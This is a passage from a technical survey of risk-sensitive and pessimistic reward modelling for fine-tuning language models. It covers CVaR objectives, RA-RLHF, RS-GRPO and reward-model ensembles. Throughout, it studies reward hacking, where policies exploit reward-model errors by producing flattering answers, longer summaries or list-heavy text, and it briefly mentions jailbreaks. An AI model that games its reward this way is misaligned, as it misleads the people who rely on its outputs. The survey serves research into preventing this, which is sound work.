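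Siththaranjan and colleagues applied their method to chatbot data in which some comparisons rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. A harmful answer to a jailbreak may look good to a rater judging helpfulness but bad to one judging harmlessness, so the distribution of its scores has a low tail. Ranking responses by a low quantile instead of the mean made the reward model less likely to prefer such answers. This improvement requires that some of the data penalise harm.

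### Quantile reward models

Dorka's quantile reward model learns from numerical ratings as well as comparisons. It has two stages:

1. For each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, it predicts 19 percentiles of the rating, from the 5th to the 95th. The predictions are linear in the features of a frozen Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.
2. A second network reads the prompt and assigns a weight to each attribute. Each percentile of the final score is the weighted sum of the attributes' percentiles. Training on preference pairs adjusts only the weights, using the mean of the final distribution.

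Dorka's quantile reward model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. A Bradley–Terry model with the same base scored 83.6, but ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts a single number for each attribute, scored 90.8. Most of the improvement over Bradley–Terry therefore seems to come from rating separate attributes, and the quantiles add at most 0.4 points. Dorka suspects that the quantiles help the model cope with conflicting labels.

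RewardBench uses only the mean of the distribution, so it doesn't test whether the spread matches how much people disagree. A direct test would be to collect several ratings of each new response and compare their percentiles with the predicted ones. Dorka leaves training on conflicting labels for the same response to future work. In the current model, a wide distribution may mean that raters disagree, that some ratings are careless, or that the frozen features miss a real difference between responses.

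The model's way of combining attributes can also hide a conflict between them. If a response is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, equal weights give it a final score of 0.5 with no spread. Adding percentiles also treats the attributes as if they always rose and fell together, so the lowest helpfulness rating is paired with the lowest safety rating.

Dorka then trained two policies with this reward model. One maximised the mean score and the other maximised the mean of −exp(−λr), which gives low scores more weight, much like a risk-averse entropic measure. The second policy had higher scores between the 5th and 25th percentiles and a similar mean. But the same reward model was used for training and evaluation, so the experiment shows that the objective worked as intended, but not that people would find fewer responses offensive or useless.

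### Errors that all the raters share

With the 60/40 split, an accurate distributional reward model would give flattery a score of 8 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The CVaR of that distribution at level 0.4 would be −10, a clear warning. More ratings would estimate the split more precisely but wouldn't remove it, because the raters want different things. Developers would still have to decide how much weight to give each group.

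The warning disappears if every rater likes flattery, because the distribution is then a single point at 8, even if the designers agree with H2. It also disappears if developers collect many ratings per pair and keep only the majority's choice. Flattery then wins nearly every comparison, and the data no longer reflect the 40% of raters who dislike it. After risk-sensitive fine-tuning, we discuss a different approach, which uses reward models designed to estimate the uncertainty in their own scores.

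## How have risk-sensitive objectives been used to fine-tune language models?

Most of the distributional methods in the previous section still trained the policy on a mean, but other researchers have changed the objective. They have used risk-averse objectives mainly to make models less toxic, and risk-seeking ones mainly in mathematics, where one correct solution among many attempts can be enough.

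### Training on the worst episodes

Some prompts invite a toxic reply, and a model that scores well on average may still do badly on them. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, concentrated training on such cases with a method called RA-RLHF, for risk-averse reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and let the policy write one response to each.
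2. Score the responses with a fixed reward model.
3. Keep the lowest-scoring episodes and discard the rest.
4. Update the policy and its critic on those episodes with PPO and the usual KL penalty.

The number of episodes kept follows the soft-risk schedule of Greenberg and colleagues. In a test on film reviews, the first 30 of 194 updates used all 128 episodes in the batch. The number then fell steadily until, by update 185, only the worst 52 (40%) were kept. Training also began from a model already fine-tuned on positive text, to give the policy more good responses to learn from.

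RA-RLHF only approximates the CVaR policy gradient. The true gradient pushes down the probability of every response in the tail, but PPO rescales the advantages to average zero, so the better responses among the worst 40% can become more likely.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In one, the model had to finish an IMDB film review positively. In the other two, it had to continue a comment (Jigsaw) or web text (RealToxicityPrompts) without toxicity. They used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) for all three tasks and GPT-J (6 billion) for the reviews only. The table gives average classifier scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, where higher is better.

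| Task and model | Original model | Ordinary training | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, GPT-2 | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| IMDB, GPT-J | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw, GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The GPT-2 results for ordinary training and RA-RLHF are averages over three training runs. On IMDB those runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The GPT-J result comes from a single run that covered only 70% of the training data.

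Mean scores over all prompts also rose, from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J and from 4.29 to 4.58 for GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts. This is surprising, because a policy that fully maximised the mean couldn't have a lower mean than a risk-averse one. Ordinary training must have stopped short of the best mean score, or the KL penalty must have restricted it more than it restricted risk-averse training. In a further test on IMDB, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 also raised GPT-2's mean score, from 1.57 to 1.76.

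Risk-sensitive fine-tuning slightly reduced fluency. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was 4 to 7% higher than after ordinary training. Chaudhary and colleagues measured it on fixed, human-written passages, so the increase reflects how far the model had drifted from ordinary writing, not how well its own responses read.

### When the same classifier trains and tests

For IMDB and Jigsaw, the same classifier supplied the training reward and scored the final models, so these tests can show that RA-RLHF raises low scores but not whether the scores are right.

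In one of the paper's examples, a review calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continues "was fantastic and I loved". The classifier scores this 0.69, against −1.50 for the response from ordinary training. If the designers want a review that makes sense, this example suggests that the reward is sometimes misspecified on the kind of prompt that RA-RLHF emphasises.

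### One policy for many risk levels

A developer who wants a different level of caution has to train RA-RLHF again. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead trained one policy that takes the risk level α as an input. For each prompt, the objective is

CVaR at level α of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x, α)/π_ref(y | x))]

where the tail runs across different responses to the same prompt. Training averages this over prompts and risk levels.

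The general formula for CVaR requires a threshold z, and the best threshold differs between prompts and risk levels, so a second network learns to predict it. At α = 0.2, each response that scores above the predicted threshold pushes the prediction up by one unit, and every other response pushes it down by four. These pushes cancel when a fifth of the responses score at or below the threshold. The policy update then penalises responses according to how far they fall short of the threshold. A poor prediction can only make the estimated CVaR too low, because the true CVaR is the formula's maximum over all thresholds.

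The researchers fed the risk level α into the language model by adding five sets of adjustments to its attention layers and a small network that mixes them according to α. This added about 1% to the model's parameters. Writing α into the prompt instead worked less well.

Taking the tail across prompts rather than across the responses to each prompt can greatly change which bad responses count. Suppose half of all prompts are hostile and every response to them scores 2. On the other half, the model usually scores 9, but one response in ten is an insult that scores 3. At level 0.1, RA-RLHF's batch-wide tail contains only responses to hostile prompts, so it misses the insults that a separate tail for each prompt would include. Human comparisons also leave an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which doesn't affect which responses fall in that prompt's own tail.

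Liu and colleagues trained at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. The table gives the CVaR of harmlessness and sentiment scores for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Each policy trained at only one level used RA-RLHF.

| Policy | Harmlessness, α = 0.2 | Harmlessness, α = 0.8 | Sentiment, α = 0.2 | Sentiment, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
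| Trained at 0.1 only | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained at 0.9 only | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Trained at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

In experiments with Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the single policy nearly matched policies trained separately for each level. The researchers also prove that the loss at an untrained level between two trained ones exceeds the loss at the trained levels by at most an amount proportional to the gap between levels.

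But for harmlessness, a policy trained only at α = 0.1 did almost as well at every level tested, so adjusting the risk level helped little. For sentiment, adjusting it seems more useful at α = 0.8, although the standard deviation across runs was 0.2 or more.

These scores again come from the models that supplied the training reward. As a partial check, the researchers had another language model, Gemma 4, judge safety. It always preferred the risk-conditioned policy to the original model on the harmlessness task, and slightly preferred the separately trained policies to the risk-conditioned one. The comparison didn't include a policy trained to maximise the mean, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement over the original model came from risk aversion.

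### Does the risk level change the best answer?

In principle, the policy that maximises the mean KL-penalised reward should also be the best policy at every risk level α in Liu and colleagues' problem. They apply CVaR to the reward minus the KL term. As an earlier section showed, this quantity is the same for every response to a prompt under the mean-maximising policy, so its CVaR equals its mean at every α. No other policy can have a higher CVaR, because a policy's CVaR never exceeds its mean and no policy has a higher mean than this one.

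The same is true if the CVaR is taken across prompts, since an unrestricted policy can choose its best answer to each prompt separately. This argument assumes that the reward model always gives the same score to the same response. It doesn't apply to an agent whose tools can fail, because the safest action can then differ from the one with the highest mean.

For single answers, risk aversion mainly changes which scores training focuses on improving. A small model with limited training can't reach the optimum on every prompt, and a risk-averse objective directs more of that training to the low scores. This would explain why RA-RLHF raised the mean as well as the tail.

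### Risk aversion in mathematics

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used risk aversion to focus training on hard mathematics problems. A verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares responses to the same question, so a question provides no training signal when every response is wrong.

RiskPO puts one response to each of five questions into a bundle and adds up their scores. It then gives extra weight to the lowest fifth of bundles, ordinary weight to the middle three fifths and none to the top fifth. The resulting advantages are never positive, so it works by making responses in poor bundles less likely. This pushes the policy away from repeated wrong answers, but it also makes correct answers in poor bundles less likely.

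A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RiskPO averaged 46.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.4% with GRPO and 43.9% with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. Some of the differences were small. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a competition with 30 questions, RiskPO's lead over DAPO was one question. In a separate test on two easier benchmarks, treating each question alone instead of bundling questions together cut average accuracy from 68.3% to 65.8%.

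Ren and colleagues also tried the opposite objective, which puts extra weight on the best bundles. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose faster at first but stalled at 54%, while the risk-averse version reached 56%. The risk-seeking policy's responses also became much less varied.

### RS-GRPO and the best of many attempts

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, nevertheless found that a risk-seeking objective helps with mathematics. They were concerned that ordinary reinforcement learning improves a model's first answer but narrows the range of solutions it tries. Their method, RS-GRPO, maximises the entropic risk measure for each prompt, with a positive λ:

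objective = (1/λ) · log M, where M = mean of exp(λr)

The gradient of log M is the gradient of M divided by M. Because the responses come from the policy, the gradient of M is the mean of exp(λr) times the gradient of the response's log-probability. Each response therefore gets a weight of exp(λr)/(λM). Subtracting the constant 1/λ leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes it less noisy, which gives

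advantage = (1/λ) · (exp(λr)/M − 1)

As λ approaches 0, this becomes the reward minus its mean, which is the GRPO advantage without the division by the standard deviation. Developers only have to replace the advantage calculation. The table shows the effect for 16 responses with pass-or-fail rewards.

| Correct responses | Correct answer, usual advantage | Correct answer, λ = 2 | Wrong answer, usual advantage | Wrong answer, λ = 2 |
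|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 2.14 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.50 | −0.38 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.94 | −0.43 |

A rare success on a hard question counts more than twice as much as before, and a rare failure on an easy one counts less than half as much. Questions the model solves about 27% of the time now have the most influence on training, instead of those it solves 50% of the time.

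### Escaping a good but not optimal answer

Jiang and colleagues first tested the objective on a problem with 100 actions and fixed rewards. The best action had a reward of 1.0, but the policy started out concentrated around another action with a reward of 0.6. Policies trained with λ of 4 or more found the best action, while those trained with lower values stayed at 0.6.

Ordinary training can get stuck because it reinforces any action that is better than average. If a common action is slightly better than average and the best action is very rare, the common action's probability can grow so fast that the best action's probability falls. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ prevents this. Any λ above log(1/p)/Δ is enough, where p is the best action's current probability and Δ is how much better it is than the second-best action. They also prove that beyond some point a larger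 λ makes each step smaller, which slows learning.

They then trained five language models. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct. Both are averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model | Original, pass@1 / pass@32 | GRPO, pass@1 / pass@32 | RS-GRPO, pass@1 / pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7% / 30.5% | 21.4% / 37.5% | 21.3% / 42.0% |
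| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9% / 28.7% | 26.6% / 45.3% | 28.6% / 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8% / 38.4% | 27.7% / 48.1% | 30.3% / 53.1% |

RS-GRPO helped more with many attempts than with one. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two methods that optimise pass@k directly beat RS-GRPO at pass@32, with 49.8% and 51.0%, but did worse at pass@1. RS-GRPO also made answers to some easy questions less reliable. This happened for about 3% of questions that the GRPO model always answered correctly, while the reverse happened for 1%.

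RS-GRPO did not beat the original Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the models were given many attempts per problem. On the MATH500 benchmark, for example, Llama's pass@32 was 89.6% before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after RS-GRPO. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from where these models started.

### Why opposite objectives can both help

RiskPO is risk-averse and RS-GRPO is risk-seeking, but both direct training towards hard questions. RiskPO gives more weight to low scores across questions, which come from the hard ones. RS-GRPO compares several answers to the same question and gives more weight to high scores, and a rare high score is a success on a hard question. Training with a risk-seeking version of RiskPO stalled because the highest-scoring bundles of questions consist mostly of ones the model can already answer.

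With a reliable verifier, all these objectives also have the same ideal solution, answering every question correctly, and risk-seeking affects how training gets there. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies the same exponential objective to a single problem, where only the best solution found matters. In that setting, a large λ early in training causes instability, while a small λ later makes the advantages vanish as improvements become harder to find. Jiang and colleagues tried several schedules for varying λ during training, but none gave a better pass@1 than keeping it at 2.

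### Seeking the upper tail of a learned reward

When a learned reward model replaces the verifier, a very high score may reflect a rare success or a rare error by the reward model. Suppose 15 of 16 responses to a prompt score 5 and the last one, which flatters the user, scores 8. Its usual advantage is 2.8. With λ = 1, its advantage is 8.2, so if the 8 is wrong, training reinforces the flattering response almost three times as strongly.

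RS-GRPO's experiments used verified answers. The method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* also relies on a program that checks solutions. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) builds on that method and states that its own exploration bonus would need recalibrating for a learned or noisy verifier. The evidence about learned rewards is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from best-of-n selection, which also favours the highest scores.

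In the proxy-and-gold experiment, the gold score eventually fell as n grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses this pattern for a family of selection methods. As selection gets stronger, the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, selecting more strongly after the peak changes the model's output further without improving it.

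*Chasing the Tail* (2025) proves that for procedures that make the best possible trade-off between reward and change to the model, the harm from a misspecified reward depends mainly on errors among high-scoring responses. Its experiments with rewards based on written grading criteria support this. A reward model can therefore rank ordinary responses well and still work poorly for risk-seeking training. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes one way this can happen, in which a response is selected because of features unrelated to the true reward.

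Scores alone can't establish whether the upper tail of their distribution is trustworthy. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the shape of that tail to choose between optimistic and pessimistic selection, but two reward models can have identical score distributions and give high scores to different responses. *Whether or Where?* (2026) instead compares the ranking by score with the responses' true usefulness, which requires labelled outcomes. A developer considering risk-seeking training on a learned reward would need such labels for the highest-scoring responses, and would have to label new ones as training produced them.

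### Risk aversion with corrupted comparisons

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) combines protection against bad runs with some protection against a wrong reward. The agent learns while it acts. After each run, a rater compares it with a fixed reference run, and an adversary may reverse the rater's answer, up to C times over K runs. The aim is a high static CVaR under the true reward.

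The algorithm gives less weight to a comparison when it concerns features of the reward about which the agent knows little, because a false answer there would do the most damage. It then builds a set of rewards consistent with the comparisons, wide enough to allow for C false answers. If the transition probabilities are known, the total shortfall in CVaR over all K runs is, up to constants, logarithms and smaller terms, at most

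(d/κ) · √(K/α) + dC/(κα)

where d is the number of reward features and κ is a lower bound on how strongly the raters' choices respond to differences in reward.

The first term comes from learning the reward from honest but noisy comparisons, and the second from the reversed answers. The second grows faster as α falls, because CVaR can multiply the weight of a single bad run by 1/α. At α = 0.2, the second term is five times as large as it is for the mean, while the first is only 2.2 times as large. As K grows, the first term's average per run shrinks towards zero. The second term's average does too if C stays fixed, but if the adversary reverses a constant share of the answers, the second term grows in proportion to K and its average doesn't shrink.

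When the agent must also learn the transition probabilities, a third term accounts for estimating them. Suppose a run returns 0 with a small probability and 1 otherwise. At α = 0.2, an error of 0.01 in the probability of returning 0 changes the CVaR by 0.05.

The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that honest answers follow a known formula based on that reward, and that the developer knows an upper limit on C. If all raters liked flattery, the second assumption would fail. Counting the affected answers as reversed would make C grow with the number of comparisons, and the bound would then be of little use.

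The method also differs from a max-min policy in that it plans optimistically, for the reward in its set that gives the highest CVaR. With both H1 and H2 in the set, it would try flattery first and rely on the raters' answers to correct it. The guarantee limits the total loss during learning, so it allows some bad runs.

Ni and Lai tested the method on a small artificial problem with two steps and nine options, not on a language model. When transitions were known and 20 answers were reversed in 6,000 runs, the method's total shortfall was about 2,600 to 2,700, compared with 5,400 to 5,500 for a version that weighted all comparisons equally. A third version ignored the possibility of reversed answers. It sometimes had a smaller shortfall than either, but with 80 reversals its set of rewards failed to retain the true reward in every trial.

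## How have worst-case rewards been used to fine-tune language models?

Most of the risk-sensitive methods in the previous section relied on a single reward model. Researchers who worry about a wrong reward have instead trained policies on a deliberately low estimate of each response's reward, an approach they call pessimism. The estimate should drop most where the reward is most uncertain. In early work on language models, researchers measured this uncertainty by training several reward models and checking how much their scores differed.

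### Three ways to combine reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores of an ensemble, a group of reward models trained for the same task, into one reward:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum of the scores
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

Suppose an ensemble has ten reward models. Nine score flattery at 8, as H1 does, and one scores it at −10, as H2 does. All ten give the same scores to the other two options, using the mean, 6, for the tool call.

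| Option | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tool call | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Flattering answer | 6.2 | −10 | 3.28 |

A policy trained on the mean still produces flattery. Under the other two rules, one member whose rewards differ from the others' is enough to make the tool call the better choice. Taking the minimum separately for each response amounts to using a rectangular set, because the adversary can pick a different member for each response. A good response therefore gets a low reward if any member underrates it.

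Coste and colleagues tested the rules with Gao and colleagues' proxy-and-gold design. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model, learned from the same data and differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. In some experiments they also reversed 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

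In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when the researchers used the ensemble's mean reward, but not when they used the minimum or the variance rule.

With PPO, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which kept its gold score well below the ensembles'.

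The researchers also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed about the policy's responses. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was finding responses that some members overrated. Larger reward models and more data also helped, and using an ensemble added a further benefit.

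The experiment favors ensembles because it reverses labels at random, which gives the members errors that partly cancel. Human raters can also make consistent errors, which every member will learn.

### When all the members make the same mistake

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and more varied ensembles. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

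Training on comparisons determines each prompt's scores only up to an arbitrary constant, so the researchers first had to make the members' scores comparable. If one member's scores for a prompt are all 20 points higher than another's, the first member never determines the minimum. They therefore added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

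Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. On the task of summarizing Reddit posts, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time on average, as scored by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretrained model and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. The rule for combining scores mattered less. Taking the mean usually worked about as well as any other rule, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

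The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those comparisons, to judge the outputs. PaLM 2 also preferred outputs obtained with ensembles to those obtained with single reward models, but its judgments showed more reward hacking. After reinforcement learning, win rates fell as policies moved further from the original, a decline that the larger reward model's scores had only partly shown.

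All members of an ensemble shared some errors. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. Summaries became twice as long after training on summary quality. After training on factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. The ensembles didn't prevent any of this, because all their members scored these changes as improvements.

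Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If all ten members in the example score flattery at 8, all three rules also give it 8.

A small ensemble can also miss a plausible hypothesis by chance. If each member independently had a 10% chance of learning H2, there would be a 59% chance that all five members of an ensemble learned H1. Members that share a pretrained model and data are not independent, so this chance could be higher.

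### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five reward models needs five times as much computation as a single model to score each response. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used a single 1.3-billion-parameter model with three output layers. In a proxy-and-gold test with PPO, this model achieved gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models, after one epoch of training instead of three.

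*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other ways to save computation. One is to give each member its own small set of adjustments to a shared model, which an earlier comparison found more effective against reward hacking than separate output layers. Another is to average the members' weights into one model, which can be more reliable on unfamiliar text but outputs only one score, so it can't be used to measure how much the members disagree.

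Output layers that share most of a network are also more likely to make the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that three output layers on one pretrained model will tend to miss the same problems.

### One formula for all three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive a single reward that includes the three rules as special cases. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity r with distribution p, which represents the developer's belief. An adversary can replace p with another distribution Q, but the KL divergence between them counts as a cost:

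effective reward = minimum over Q of [mean of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p)]

To solve this, let M be the mean of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q* give each reward a probability proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β). Writing out the KL divergences shows that

mean of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β · log M

The divergence on the right is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*. The minimum is therefore

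effective reward = −β · log(mean of exp(−r/β) under p)

This is the entropic risk measure with λ = −1/β, applied to beliefs about the reward instead of returns from different runs. The adversary here lowers a response's reward only if the developer's belief already includes lower values, whereas the adversary behind the ordinary KL penalty lowers rewards according to how far the policy has moved.

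The three rules follow from the formula:

- When β is very large, any change to p costs too much, so the effective reward is the mean.
- As β approaches 0, the adversary puts all its probability on the lowest reward that p allows, so the effective reward is the minimum.
- If p is a normal distribution, the effective reward is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

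For other distributions, the last expression is only an approximation. Suppose H2 has probability 0.1 and β is 5. For flattery, M is 0.9 · exp(−1.6) + 0.1 · exp(2), or about 0.92, so the effective reward is 0.41. The normal (Gaussian) approximation gives 6.2 − 29.16/10 = 3.28.

The approximation understates the risk because it treats unexpectedly high and low rewards as equally likely, while flattery has a small chance of a very bad reward. Under the exact formula, the adversary raises H2's probability from 10% to 80%. Adding the approximation's next term, which accounts for this asymmetry, subtracts another 2.8 points.

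At small values of β, the shortcut fails in the opposite direction:

| β | Exact effective reward of flattery | Gaussian shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.88 | 5.91 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 3.28 |
| 2 | −5.40 | −1.09 |
| 1 | −7.70 | −8.38 |
| 0.5 | −8.85 | −22.96 |

The value in the last row is below −10, the lowest reward under either hypothesis. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure in a made-up ensemble where eight members give a response a high reward and two don't.

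They still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because one low score can dominate the exact formula and a few scores give little information about the shape of a distribution. Even the variance has a typical error of about 71% when estimated from five scores. But the shortcut removes much of the protection against rare, severe errors.

The earlier reference policy flatters 5% of the time. With a KL penalty of β = 5, this rate rises to 8% after training on H1 and to 5.8% after training on the mean over both hypotheses. Training on the shortcut instead lowers it from 5% to 3.3%, and training on the exact effective reward lowers it to 1.9%.

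The sign in the formula determines whether it is pessimistic or optimistic. One Bayesian derivation assumes that a response's probability of being optimal is proportional to exp(r/β). It gives β · log(mean of exp(r/β)), which is optimistic. This version values flattery at 7.49, above its mean reward of 6.2, so doubt about the reward makes flattery more attractive.

Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the policy's KL penalty and the adversary's penalty, but they note that the two can differ. When they are equal, a developer who lowers β to let the policy change more also makes the adversary more powerful. The protection also depends on whether p reflects real doubt. As with CVaR, H2 has no effect if its probability is 0.

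### Confidence regions from a reward model's features

A single reward model can also supply a set of rewards. Its last layer typically computes the score as w · h, where h is a list of numerical features of the response and w is a list of learned weights. One can keep the features fixed and consider other plausible weights.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives the worst case. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features over ordinary responses from the model before reinforcement learning. If the set contains every error Δ in the weights for which Δᵀ Σ Δ is at most B, then for any response

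worst-case reward = w · h − √B · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

The penalty is large when a response has features that ordinary responses rarely have. Suppose h measures the difference from a typical response, and there are two independent features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response loses √B points if it differs by one unit in the first feature, and 10√B points if it differs by one unit in the second, because ordinary responses give so little information about the second feature's weight.

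The penalty is smaller if the adversary has to choose one error for the whole policy instead of a separate error for each response. Suppose half the policy's responses are one unit above typical in the second feature and half are one unit below. Separate errors would lower every reward by 10√B. A single error in the weights would lower half the rewards and raise the other half by the same amount, so the mean would not change.

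AdvPO, the method in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), estimates uncertainty from last-layer features, which avoids training several models. The researchers tested the estimate with a policy and reward model of 7 billion parameters and a gold model of 13 billion. The estimated uncertainty generally rose when the proxy and gold scores diverged during training. It was a better signal of this divergence than disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together had roughly as many parameters as the single reward model.

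Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this kind of set accounts for the limited number of comparisons but assumes that the features are adequate. More comparisons shrink the set, even when they all contain the same bias. If the data contain plenty of flattery and the raters like it, flattery will get a high weight and a small penalty.

### An adversary that must explain the comparisons

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) replaces the strict boundary of a confidence region with a penalty. The adversary can choose any reward in a given class, but it pays for explaining the human comparisons badly. The policy maximises

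minimum over r of [η · (gain over the baseline under r) + loss of r on the comparisons]

Here the gain is the policy's mean reward minus a baseline policy's mean reward, minus the usual KL penalty. Subtracting the baseline cancels the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. The loss measures how badly r predicts the raters' choices, and η sets how much weight the adversary gives to lowering the policy's gain.

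Suppose the class contains only H1 and H2, the policy always flatters, the baseline never does, and η is 0.1. Switching from H1 to H2 lowers the first term by 0.1 × 18 = 1.8. If the raters choose between flattery and plain answers as H1 predicts, the switch also raises the loss on each such comparison by about 14.1. The adversary therefore chooses H2 only if these comparisons make up less than about 13% of the data. If they make up more, it chooses H1, even if the designers agree with H2.

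A guarantee follows from the max-min objective if the class contains the true reward. The learned policy's objective is at least as high as any rival policy's, and the adversary could have chosen the true reward against the learned policy. Combining these facts gives

shortfall against the rival ≤ (amount by which r′ undervalues the rival) − (extra loss of r′)/η

where r′ is the reward the adversary would choose against the rival, and the extra loss is relative to the true reward's. If the comparisons cover the responses of both the rival and the baseline, r′ can't undervalue the rival by much without predicting the comparisons badly, so the shortfall is small. The guarantee is weak against rivals whose responses rarely appear in the data. It also assumes that the raters' choices reflect the true reward.

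Developers don't have to train the adversary separately. If one can swap the order of the maximum and the minimum, the calculation becomes much simpler. For any fixed reward, the best KL-penalised policy π satisfies r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the objective turns the adversary's loss into the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO). The gain over the baseline becomes, apart from a constant,

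−β · (mean of log π(y | x) over the baseline's responses)

This is β times the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, which is smallest when the policy imitates the baseline. Developers then only have to choose baseline responses, such as the preferred ones in the data, and minimise the DPO loss plus ηβ times the supervised loss on them. In this setting, the added supervised loss protects against a set of rewards.

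Staying close to the initial model may not provide enough pessimism alone. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that one comparison involving a poor, rarely sampled response can lead several methods to a very bad policy, even when the data cover the good responses well. These methods include DPO and χPO, which uses the chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues' guarantee for χPO assumes bounded implied rewards and a suitable β, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

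### Building pessimism into the reward model

Another option is to change the reward model before training the policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned an ordinary reward model to give lower scores to responses it might otherwise overrate, then trained policies by PPO with and without a KL penalty. Removing the penalty led to reward hacking with the original reward model, but it improved the policy with the pessimistic one. The paper concludes that a KL penalty is unnecessary with a pessimistic reward, but this holds only if the fine-tuning catches the errors that the policy would otherwise exploit.

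The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* is based on random network distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another, fixed network on familiar data. It usually makes larger errors on unfamiliar data, so a large error can serve as a warning that the data is unfamiliar. The researchers proved that this kind of caution can improve best-of-n selection, but only in simplified settings with linear or two-layer networks, which they stress are not realistic models of language. Hahami and colleagues also mention work by Gupta and colleagues (2025) that adds pessimism to a policy objective based directly on preferences.

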